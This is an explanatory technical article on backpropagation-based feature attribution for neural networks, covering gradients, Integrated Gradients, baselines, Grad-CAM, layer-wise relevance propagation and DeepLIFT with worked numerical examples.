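# Strengths and weaknesses of backpropagation-based feature attribution for language and vision models

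## What is backpropagation-based feature attribution?

Backpropagation-based feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a neural network. Each technique sends a signal backward through the network, from the output to the input, to give every part of the input (a word piece, a pixel, a patch of an image) a number for its share in that output. In the general task, as described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a model f turns an input with d features into one number, and a feature-attribution method returns d numbers that divide the credit or blame for it among the features. The number being explained is called the target score.

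The survey *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses the running example of a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, applied to the review *This movie is great. I love it.* An attribution map for this review gives each word and punctuation mark a number. If the target score is the classifier's score for "positive", the map might give 1.9 to *great*, 1.6 to *love*, 0.2 to *movie* and something near zero to everything else (the figures are invented). A negative number would mean that a word lowered the score.

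For an image classifier, the map has the same height and width as the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and computed one value per pixel for a given photograph and class. A colour pixel enters the network as three numbers, for red, green and blue, so they took the largest of the three resulting magnitudes. A bright pixel in their maps is therefore one where a small change would move the class score a lot, but the map doesn't show whether the score would rise or fall. The heat-maps of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, have both positive and negative values. In a "cat" map, a positive pixel counts as evidence that a cat is present and a negative one as evidence against, so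 the two kinds of map can look alike for the same photograph but mean different things.

### From the input to a score and back

A neural network turns its input into an output through a long series of simple numerical steps, called the forward pass. Pixels are already numbers, but text must first be converted to numbers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The forward pass starts from these embeddings, so a backward signal reaches every entry of every embedding, and the attribution method has to combine the signal's values for each token into one number.

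A classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. It matters whether one explains the logit or the probability. Simonyan and colleagues, who also used gradients to generate synthetic images typical of a class, used the logit because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. When they tried the probability, the images were poor.

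A language model also outputs one logit for each possible next token. The target score can be one of these logits, a token's log probability, or the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens. Each of these is a single number, and *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) finds that all the gradient-based methods it reviews are restricted to single-number targets.

The gradient of the target score has one entry for each input number. Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if that number alone changed by a tiny amount. Software computes all the entries together in a backward pass, which starts at the score and applies the chain rule step by step until it reaches the input. Developers use the same procedure in training to work out how to adjust the network's weights. Attribution keeps the weights fixed and uses the derivatives with respect to the input.

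A toy network with two inputs, a and b, shows the mechanics. Let its score be

s = 2 × max(0, 3a − b).

The max(0, ·) is a ReLU, a common unit that leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For a = 2 and b = 1, the forward pass gives 3a − b = 5 and a score of 10. The backward pass multiplies the local rates of change along each branch. The rate is 2 for the last step, 1 for the ReLU because its input is positive, and then 3 on the branch to a and −1 on the branch to b. The gradient is therefore 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 for a and 2 × 1 × (−1) = −2 for b.

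### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models and many vision models are transformers, which have some parts that make the backward pass more complicated than in the toy network. A transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token or image patch and updates all of them through a stack of blocks. The survey's example sentiment classifier, built on the language model BERT, has 12 such blocks and predicts the label from the final vector of a special token that represents the whole text.

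Attention is the step that moves information between positions. For each position, the model computes attention weights over the positions it can draw on, using a softmax to make the weights positive and sum to one. It also computes a value vector for each position by transforming that position's current representation. The output of attention is the average of the value vectors under those weights. Because the weights also depend on the input, a word can influence the result through both its value vector and its effect on the weights, and an attribution method has to handle both.

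Every block also contains residual connections and layer normalisation. A residual connection adds a step's input to its output, so information can bypass the step. During the backward pass, the signal must split between the bypass and the step. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies a learned rescaling. The effect of each entry on the output therefore depends on all the others, and doubling the whole input vector barely changes the output.

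### Gradient methods, propagation methods and their rivals

These methods fall into two groups. Gradient methods use ordinary derivatives, either raw or after further processing such as multiplying by the input or averaging over many inputs. Propagation methods replace the chain rule with custom rules for each kind of layer. They start from the value of the score and pass it back layer by layer as "relevance". The main family of propagation methods is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues defined by the constraint that total relevance must stay the same from one layer to the next (conservation). They stress that many different rules satisfy this constraint, and some of those rules give senseless maps.

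In the toy network, the hidden unit receives a relevance of 10. Inputs a and b contributed 6 and −1 to the unit's sum of 5, so a proportional split assigns 12 to a and −2 to b, which add up to the score of 10. The gradient entries, 6 and −2, add up to 4, and the definition of a gradient doesn't require them to add up to the score.

We can also score inputs without a backward pass, by removing them one at a time. Setting a to zero switches the ReLU off and reduces the output from 10 to zero, while setting b to zero raises it to 12, so the leave-one-out scores are 10 for a and −2 for b. Input a therefore receives 6, 12 or 10 depending on the method, even though all three calculations are correct. Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that every feature-attribution method makes assumptions, and that a score has meaning only relative to those assumptions.

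Removing parts of the input is more intuitive than a backward pass because it measures an actual change in the output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. But removal requires running the model repeatedly. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, count n + 1 forward passes for an input of n words, against one forward and one backward pass for the simplest gradient methods. They add that a text with a word removed may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone.

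Reading off the attention weights takes even less compute, since the forward pass has already produced them. However, they describe only one point in the computation, and Bastings and Filippova object that by then each vector may already contain information from other words.

### Origins

Most of these ideas come from work on images, though the earliest paper usually cited also covered other data. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining a single decision by the gradient of the class probability. They applied this to iris flowers, handwritten digits and molecules, using older kinds of classifier rather than deep networks. The flower example shows why individual explanations are useful. Smaller petals distinguished one species from *Iris versicolor* and larger petals distinguished another, which a single feature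 ranking for the whole data set would have hidden. Simonyan and colleagues brought the gradient to deep image classifiers in 2013, and LRP followed in 2015. For language, Bastings and Filippova trace gradient explanations to work by Li and colleagues in 2016, and *What is relevant in a text document?* applied LRP to text classifiers, giving each input variable a relevance value for or against a class.

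### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation, such as an attribution map, that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

Suppose the sentiment classifier has learned, from a quirk of its training data, to rely on function words such as *the* and *a*. A map that highlights those words is faithful, but most readers would think it was a malfunction. A map that highlights *great* and *love* would look right to them even though it is unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues, who give the function-word example, conclude that when a map looks strange, either the model is strange or the map is wrong, and examining the map more closely will not show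 which.

A map can help its users without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who trust the nicer-looking maps would make better decisions with this system than without it, even though the highlighted words and marks are chosen at random. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement and human-made labels.

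Simonyan and colleagues used their attribution maps, together with a colour-based segmentation step, to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, even though they hadn't trained on object locations. The maps clearly contain information about where objects are. But the competition scored the boxes against where people see the object, which may differ from the parts of the image the network relies on. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and score badly.

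Later experiments support the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines explanation-guided learning, in which developers use explanations during training to steer a model toward the intended evidence. Two of the training objectives improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness. A third could make models more robust to a misleading shortcut in the data while faithfulness fell.

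Faithfulness is much the harder of the two to measure, because nobody can directly observe the model's "true" reasons in a form that can be compared with a map. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with proxy tests whose conclusions vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, because every explanation simplifies and will therefore fail on some input.

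### The claims at issue

Lyu and colleagues end their treatment of the family with a list of strengths and weaknesses, and it makes a good set of claims to test. They name four strengths. One is that a spectrum of scores is easy for anyone to understand, which concerns the reader more than the model and is close to plausibility. The other three concern the methods themselves:

- **Low cost.** Gradient methods need only a handful of backward passes. Propagation methods take more work to implement, but in general both are cheaper than removing inputs.
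- **Faithfulness.** Gradients are tied by definition to the influence of the input on the output, and some propagation methods have done better than earlier ones in tests that perturb the input.
- **An account of the whole computation.** The signal passes through every layer between output and input, whereas raw attention weights describe one layer at a time.

The second claim seems overstated. The survey lists deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, among the methods with test results in their favour, but its discussion of that method includes only qualitative evidence of plausibility and describes the method's faithfulness as unverified.

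On the other side of the ledger, Lyu and colleagues observe that some methods violate formal requirements which many researchers regard as necessary for faithfulness. That objection belongs with the claim of faithfulness and stands or falls with it. The remaining three weaknesses are separate:

- **Poor fit to higher-level features.** The scores attach to pixels and tokens. It is unclear, on the survey's account, how one would take a gradient with respect to grammatical gender, a syntactic dependency or the fact that two phrases refer to the same person.
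- **Poor fit to outputs other than class labels.** A generated paragraph or a parse tree offers no single number from which to start the backward pass.
- **Instability.** Two inputs that hardly differ can receive drastically different maps.

The survey appeared in early 2024, and research has continued on several of these points. For instance, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares gradient methods with several variants of LRP on transformer language models, and it covers internal representations and weights as well as input tokens.

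## How do gradient methods score an input?

All gradient methods start from derivatives of the target score. They differ in where they evaluate those derivatives and in what they multiply them by. Write f for the function from the input to the target score, x for the input and xᵢ for one of its entries. The plain gradient scores an entry by its derivative at the input:

∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input multiplies this by the value of the entry:

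xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

### Sensitivity and contribution

The two formulas measure different things, and a linear model is enough to show it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, whatever the amounts. Anyone deciding where to put one more dollar should choose the second. Now suppose the person holds $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. Gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, which add up to the predicted capital of $115,000, so most of the money comes from the first. (The paper prints the second product as 1,000, but its own total requires 10,000.)

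The plain gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much a small change in the input would change the output. Gradient times input measures contribution, which is how much the input's current value changed the output compared with a value of zero. Sensitivity is the right quantity for finding the smallest input change that alters the output, as an attacker does when constructing an adversarial image. Most people who ask why a model gave a particular answer want contributions.

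Simonyan and colleagues justified the plain gradient by starting with a linear model, where they took the size of a pixel's weight as its importance. They extended this to deep networks because a network is approximately linear close to any given image. The approximation need not hold for inputs further away, such as the same photograph with the object missing.

For a linear model, a feature's gradient times input equals the drop in output from setting that feature to zero, and the sum over several features equals the drop from setting them all to zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that this agreement holds for every possible group of features only when the model behaves linearly. An attribution map has one number per feature, so it can't show that two features matter only in combination. Ancona and colleagues also found that this limitation hardly mattered in a very shallow network that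 classified film reviews. Each word contributed almost independently of its context, and all the methods they compared gave equivalent results.

### From a vector to one score per token or patch

Each token has an embedding e and a vector g of derivatives, one for each entry of e. Bastings and Filippova describe two ways to reduce g to a single score. The first is the L2 norm of g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The second is the dot product g · e, which multiplies each derivative by the matching entry of e (gradient times input) and adds up the products.

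Suppose the target score is linear in one token's embedding, with gradient g = (3, −4). The norm of g is 5 for every token. The dot product of g and the token's embedding is 2 if the embedding is (2, 1), −5 if it is (1, 2), and 0 if it is (4, 3).

The norm discards the sign and doesn't account for which word is present. In a film review, *great* and *awful* could have equally large norms in the same position, even though they push the verdict in opposite directions. The norm is the steepest rate at which the model's score can rise as the embedding moves, and the direction of steepest rise usually doesn't lead to the embedding of any word. The dot product estimates how much the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, but large positive and negative products within one token can cancel, as they do for (4, 3).

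Image maps involve the same choice. Simonyan and colleagues used the maximum over colour channels, which measures sensitivity, as the norm does. Contributions can be added over the channels of a pixel or over all the pixels of a patch without changing their total.

The sign of a plain pixel gradient is easy to misread. In an example from *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), brightening the pixels of a dark ball on a bright background lowers the "ball" score, so the gradient there is negative, while for a white ball on a dark background it is positive. The sign depends on whether the ball is lighter or darker than its background, even though the ball is evidence for "ball" in both pictures. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps of photographs by taking absolute values, but found the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in their data.

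### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input network for which both formulas fail:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. But the output is 1 higher than at x = 0, and x is the only input that could have caused the difference. This problem is called saturation. The feature has already had its full effect, so slightly changing its value doesn't change the output.

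Image classifiers show the same pattern. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots a classifier's output as a photograph fades in from a reference image. The score for the correct class climbs early and levels off well before the photograph reaches full strength. A confident classifier's score is therefore often on the flat part of the curve for the pictures whose classification people want explained.

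Averaging gradients near the input doesn't solve this. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed as a remedy for visually noisy maps, adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

(1/n) × Σ ∇f(x + noise)

Here ∇f is the vector of all the derivatives, and the noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. In the example above, with inputs ranging from 0 to 2, 20% noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. Only draws below −1, about 0.6% of them, move the input from x = 2 onto the sloping part, so the averaged gradient is about 0.006. SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, but averages it over a small neighbourhood of the input.

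### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed averaging over a much longer stretch. Their method, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline input x′ that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image or a set of all-zero embeddings. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages each derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the entry has travelled:

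IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the whole change in the output. A token's score is the sum of the IG entries over its embedding, which equals the dot product of the averaged gradient and e − e′.

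Software can't evaluate the integral exactly, so it adds up gradients at m evenly spaced points. With ten steps in the example, the points are 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0. The slope is 1 at the first four. The ReLU has a kink at x = 1, so its derivative isn't defined there, and software commonly uses 0. The result is 2 × 4/10 = 0.8 instead of 1. With 100 steps, the slope is 1 at 49 points, and the result is 0.98.

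Each step requires another gradient evaluation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly non-linear. If the sum of a map's scores doesn't match the difference in output between the input and the baseline, the calculation needs more steps.

### The axioms

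Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from axioms, which are requirements they could prove a method meets, because they distrusted experimental tests of attribution. Those tests have the same weakness as removal methods, in that the altered image may be unlike anything in the training data.

The first axiom, sensitivity, states that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero score. This is different from the sensitivity that the plain gradient measures. The saturation example shows that the plain gradient and gradient times input both violate the axiom.

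Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions. A network often has more parameters than it needs, so two training runs could produce different weights that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for attributions to depend on which weights training produced. Ordinary derivatives meet the requirement because they depend only on the function.

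Completeness requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′). For Integrated Gradients on a smooth function, the proof takes a few lines. As α increases, the chain rule gives the rate of change of the output:

df/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right. This implies the sensitivity axiom. If only one feature differs from the baseline, every other feature has a distance of zero and therefore a score of zero, so the differing feature's score equals the entire change in f.

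Networks with ReLU units are not smooth, but the proof still holds if the line crosses their kinks only at isolated points, as in the saturation example. It can fail if the line runs along a kink. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) cautions that path integrals may not be well defined for networks with ReLU and max functions. For max(a, b) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), a and b are equal at every point on the line, so neither partial derivative exists there, and the split between a and b depends on how the software handles ties. The proof also requires that the output has no jumps. Mixture-of-experts models may not meet this requirement, because their routing of tokens can switch abruptly.

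Many methods other than Integrated Gradients satisfy these axioms, because any fixed smooth path from the baseline to the input gives one. Sundararajan and colleagues add a symmetry requirement to single out the straight line. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must receive equal scores. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this.

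Averaging over several paths can divide the credit differently. For min(x₁, x₂) with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over all orders, which gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. The axioms rule out some bad methods but don't identify one correct division of the credit.

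### Choosing a baseline

Completeness holds for every baseline, so it is no basis for choosing one, but the choice can change the map considerably. For the toy network s = 2 × max(0, 3a − b) at a = 2 and b = 1, Integrated Gradients gives 12 to a and −2 to b with a baseline of (0, 0), but 10 to a and 0 to b with a baseline of (0, 1). The network's output is zero at both baselines, and both sets of scores add up to 10.

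Because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a feature that equals its baseline value receives zero attribution, however much the model relies on it. With a black baseline, black pixels get no credit, so a map for "killer whale" leaves out the black parts of the whale. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example in which a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is 0. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar receives no credit for the prediction of high risk, although such a reading would be fatal.

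Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image or random noise for vision tasks. They recognise that a near-zero output isn't enough on its own, because an attacker could make tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero. Using that photograph as the baseline for "elephant" would leave traces of the microscope in the map.

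Several replacements for the black image have been proposed, each with its own cost:

- The valid image furthest from the input in pixel values has no blind spots of this kind, but it carries a lot of information about the original and so hardly represents absence.
- A blurred copy removes detail in an intuitive way, but it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours over those in smooth areas.
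- A random image can match the input at some pixels by chance. Averaging over many random images reduces this problem.
- Expected gradients averages over baselines drawn from the training data. It needs more samples than a single baseline before the scores add up properly.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares such baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images with deletion tests, which remove the pixels with the highest attribution scores first and record how fast the class score falls. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform random noise did better than most. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. A deletion test has to define a missing pixel, so it may favour a baseline that uses the same definition. The article does not conclude which baseline is best.

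*IG2* (2024) still reports no consensus on which baseline to use, and *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) suggests that there may be no baseline that suits every input. I think this is only partly right for images, where "absent" has several reasonable meanings, because a user with a specific comparison in mind can choose the baseline to match it. For example, a doctor who asks why a scan received a worse grade than a healthy one could reasonably use a healthy scan as the baseline.

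### Choosing a path

The scores also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Let f = a × b, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The straight path gives ½ to both a and b. A path that raises a to 1 before raising b gives 0 to a, because a has no effect while b is zero, and 1 to b. Both results are complete, since the scores sum to 1, the total change in f.

For images, the main reason to leave the straight line is to avoid stretches where gradients are large but have little to do with the object. The straight line brings in all the pixels at the same rate, while *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) brings in the least important ones first, and its example map of a flower pot has less noise outside the pot. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) offers a variant with no separate baseline parameter. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025)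 notes that changing the path preserves completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance but may sacrifice symmetry. A path that adapts to the model's gradients also loses the linearity of fixed paths, so the attributions for the sum of two models may not equal the sum of their attributions.

Text poses a harder problem because tokens are discrete. Halving a photograph's brightness still gives a possible photograph, but halving the embedding of *great* generally doesn't give the embedding of any token. The usual baseline, the all-zero embedding, doesn't correspond to a token either. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a valid input, but defend it because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Bastings and Filippova mention an alternative baseline, the embedding of BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word. Both ends of the line are then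 real tokens, but the points between them still are not. The total depends only on the two ends, but the points between them determine how the method divides it among the words.

Discretised Integrated Gradients addresses this by replacing the straight line with a series of points close to the embeddings of real words. The model then receives inputs closer to its training data, though the result depends on which words the path passes near.

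Sequential Integrated Gradients moves one word at a time from the baseline to its real embedding and keeps the rest of the sentence intact, which avoids inputs where every word is partway between its baseline and its real embedding. But an identity that Ancona and colleagues give for single features also applies to a word's embedding. Summing the integral over the embedding's dimensions gives exactly the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word at its baseline. Before any rescaling, the word's score is therefore a leave-one-out score, which two forward passes could have produced. The scores also no longer have to sum to the total change in output from the baseline. In the product example, removing either input takes the output from 1 to 0, so each input receives 1 and the scores sum to 2 rather than 1.

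### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the input, so it doesn't compute derivatives for individual pixels. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed the method for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter's responses form a grid, called a feature map, that keeps the image's rough layout. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because its filters tend to respond to meaningful parts of objects, and its feature maps still show where those parts are.

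Let Aᵏ be the feature map of filter k, and y the logit of the chosen class. The method first averages the gradient over all Z positions in the grid to get one weight per filter:

wₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏ, summed over positions

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ × Aᵏ)

Suppose one filter has a weight of 0.5 and responds with 4 in the top left corner of the grid. Another has a weight of −0.2 and responds with 3 in the bottom right. The top left receives 0.5 × 4 = 2. The bottom right would receive −0.2 × 3 = −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0.

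Grad-CAM resembles gradient times input, but it multiplies internal responses, rather than the input, by an averaged gradient. Because the gradient is averaged across positions, a filter has the same weight everywhere, even if its response in one corner affects the class score differently from the same response in another. The final ReLU removes evidence against the class, which Selvaraju and colleagues justify by their interest in regions that support it.

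Grad-CAM's map is coarse. In the older image networks VGG and AlexNet it has 14 × 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph. It can show that the "tiger cat" score draws on the region containing the cat, but not whether the stripes or the ears mattered. It does separate classes well. For a picture of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that the pixel-level method guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for both animals, while Grad-CAM highlighted the correct animal each time. Boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps on VGG-16 had a localisation error of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for boxes from plain gradients. However, this test measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

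## How does relevance propagation work?

LRP passes the target score backward through the network as relevance. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that feed into it, using a rule that depends on the type of layer.

### The rule for a linear layer

In a linear layer, unit j adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, the bias:

zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ

Here aᵢ is the value of input i, and the product aᵢwᵢⱼ is that input's contribution to the sum. The basic rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to the contributions:

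Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

An input usually feeds many units, and its relevance is the sum of what it receives from all of them. If the biases are zero, each unit's fractions add up to 1, so the layer passes on exactly as much relevance as it received. Conservation requires this of every layer, which makes the total relevance in each layer equal to the target score. This is stricter than completeness, which constrains only the total at the input and sets it to the difference between the target score and a baseline score. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) favors conservation because it gives relevance values a scale, so that a reader can compare any of them with the target score.

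The division by zⱼ causes trouble when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 has contributions of 5 and −4.99. Their sum is 0.01, so the inputs receive 500 and −499. The epsilon rule limits this by adding a small number ε, the stabiliser, with the same sign as zⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

With ε = 0.1, the inputs receive about 45.5 and −45.4. These add up to only 0.09, so the stabiliser absorbs 91% of the relevance. The loss is negligible for units whose sum is much larger than ε.

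Biases also absorb relevance. A unit with contributions of 3 and 1 and a bias of 1 has a sum of 5. If it receives a relevance of 10, its inputs get 6 and 2, and the remaining 2 stays with the bias. Bach and colleagues treat the bias as an extra neuron with a constant value of 1, which formally preserves conservation, although the bias's share never reaches the input. Software can instead spread that share equally over the inputs or leave the bias out of the calculation. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the token scores add up exactly to the logit only if all biases are zero. They suggest setting the biases to zero to check that an LRP program is correct.

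Activation functions such as ReLU take one number and return one number, so all the relevance passes through them unchanged. This is known as the identity rule.

### One network, several answers

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 1

y = h₁ + 2h₂ = 5

The output has a relevance of 5. The hidden units h₁ and h₂ contributed 3 and 2 to it, so they receive relevances of 3 and 2. The inputs x₁ and x₂ contributed 1 and 2 to h₁, and they receive the same amounts from it. The inputs contributed 2 and −1 to h₂, for a sum of 1. Since h₂ has a relevance of 2, x₁ receives 2/1 × 2 = 4 and x₂ receives −1/1 × 2 = −2. The final scores are 1 + 4 = 5 for x₁ and 2 − 2 = 0 for x₂.

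The network does use x₂, which raises h₁ and lowers h₂, but the two effects cancel in the output. The z⁺ rule passes relevance only along positive contributions. Under this rule, the split inside h₁ stays the same, but all of h₂'s relevance of 2 goes to x₁. The scores become 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

Two other rules can be adjusted to give results between or beyond these extremes. The αβ rule divides α times the unit's relevance among the positive contributions and −β times it among the negative ones, with α − β = 1 to preserve the total. The γ rule multiplies the positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance in proportion. The table shows the results for the small network, with the αβ rule applied only to h₂ because the other units have no negative contributions.

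| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| γ rule with γ = 1 | 3.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| z⁺ rule | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| αβ rule with α = 3, β = 2 | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All four propagation rules conserve relevance, but the score of x₂ can be positive, zero or negative. Whether x₂ appears to matter therefore depends on the rule, and conservation doesn't help us choose one.

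A score of zero correctly describes the effect of changing x₂. With x₁ = 1, the output is 5 for every value of x₂ from 0 to 4. The z⁺ rule's score of 2 reflects x₂'s support for one of the two active hidden units but omits its suppression of the other, so it does not measure the effect of x₂ on the output.

Researchers choose rules largely from experience with a type of model. Arras and colleagues report that the epsilon rule works well for language, while αβ and γ rules suit convolutional image networks better. The z⁺ rule also has a theoretical justification from deep Taylor decomposition, which derives propagation rules by approximating each unit with a linear function. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes that the z⁺ rule is identical to Excitation Backprop, which was developed separately.

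### When basic LRP equals gradient times input

In the small network, the gradient is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 for x₁ and 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0 for x₂. Gradient times input is therefore (5, 0), the same result as the basic rule gives. Ancona and colleagues proved that the two methods agree in networks whose only non-linear units are ReLUs, apart from the effect of the stabiliser.

The reason becomes clear if we divide each unit's relevance by its value. In a linear layer, the basic rule then reads

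Rᵢ/aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × Rⱼ/zⱼ

which is how the chain rule passes a gradient back through the same layer. The two calculations can differ only at the activation functions. For a function g, the chain rule multiplies the signal by the slope g′(z), while the identity rule multiplies it by the ratio g(z)/z. Both equal 1 for an active ReLU, and an inactive one passes nothing back in either case. Biases don't disturb the agreement, since gradient times input gives them no share either.

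With other activation functions, the results can differ greatly. The tanh function levels off for large inputs, so at z = 3 its slope is about 0.01, while the ratio of its output to its input is about 0.33. LRP therefore still passes relevance through a saturated tanh unit when the gradient has almost vanished.

But in ReLU networks, basic LRP has the same saturation problem as gradient times input. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU outputs 0, so it contributes nothing to the function's value of 1. The bias receives all the relevance, and x receives 0.

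### DeepLIFT, Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced in 2017, avoids this failure by comparing the input with a reference input. It runs the network on both and records how much each unit changes. At each activation function, its basic rule replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input. The attribution scores add up to the change in the target score.

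In the saturation example with a reference of 0, the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio of output change to input change is ½. The input x changes by 2 and enters the ReLU with a weight of −1, and the ReLU's output has a weight of −1 in the score. The attribution is 2 × (−1) × ½ × (−1) = 1, the same as with Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT needs far fewer passes than Integrated Gradients, but the user still has to choose a reference, which raises the same difficulties as choosing a baseline. According to Ancona and colleagues, DeepLIFT reduces to the epsilon rule when the reference is zero, the network has no biases, and every activation function returns zero for an input of zero.

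Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation differ from ordinary backpropagation only in how they pass the signal back through a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation lets the signal through if the unit was active in the forward pass. Deconvnet, which Zeiler and Fergus used to visualise image networks, ignores whether the unit was active and lets the signal through only if it is positive. Guided Backpropagation requires both conditions. If a signal of −2 arrives at an active ReLU, ordinary backpropagation passes on −2 and the other two methods pass on 0. If a signal of 2 arrives at an inactive ReLU, Deconvnet passes on 2 and the other two pass on 0. Discarding negative signals at every layer produces cleaner pictures, but the values don't add up to the score or to any other known total.

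### What breaks in a transformer

The rules so far cover linear layers and activation functions that act on one number at a time. A transformer also contains softmax functions, products of two activations, and layer normalisation. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) treats gradient times input as a propagation rule and compares the relevance that enters each of these parts with the relevance that leaves it.

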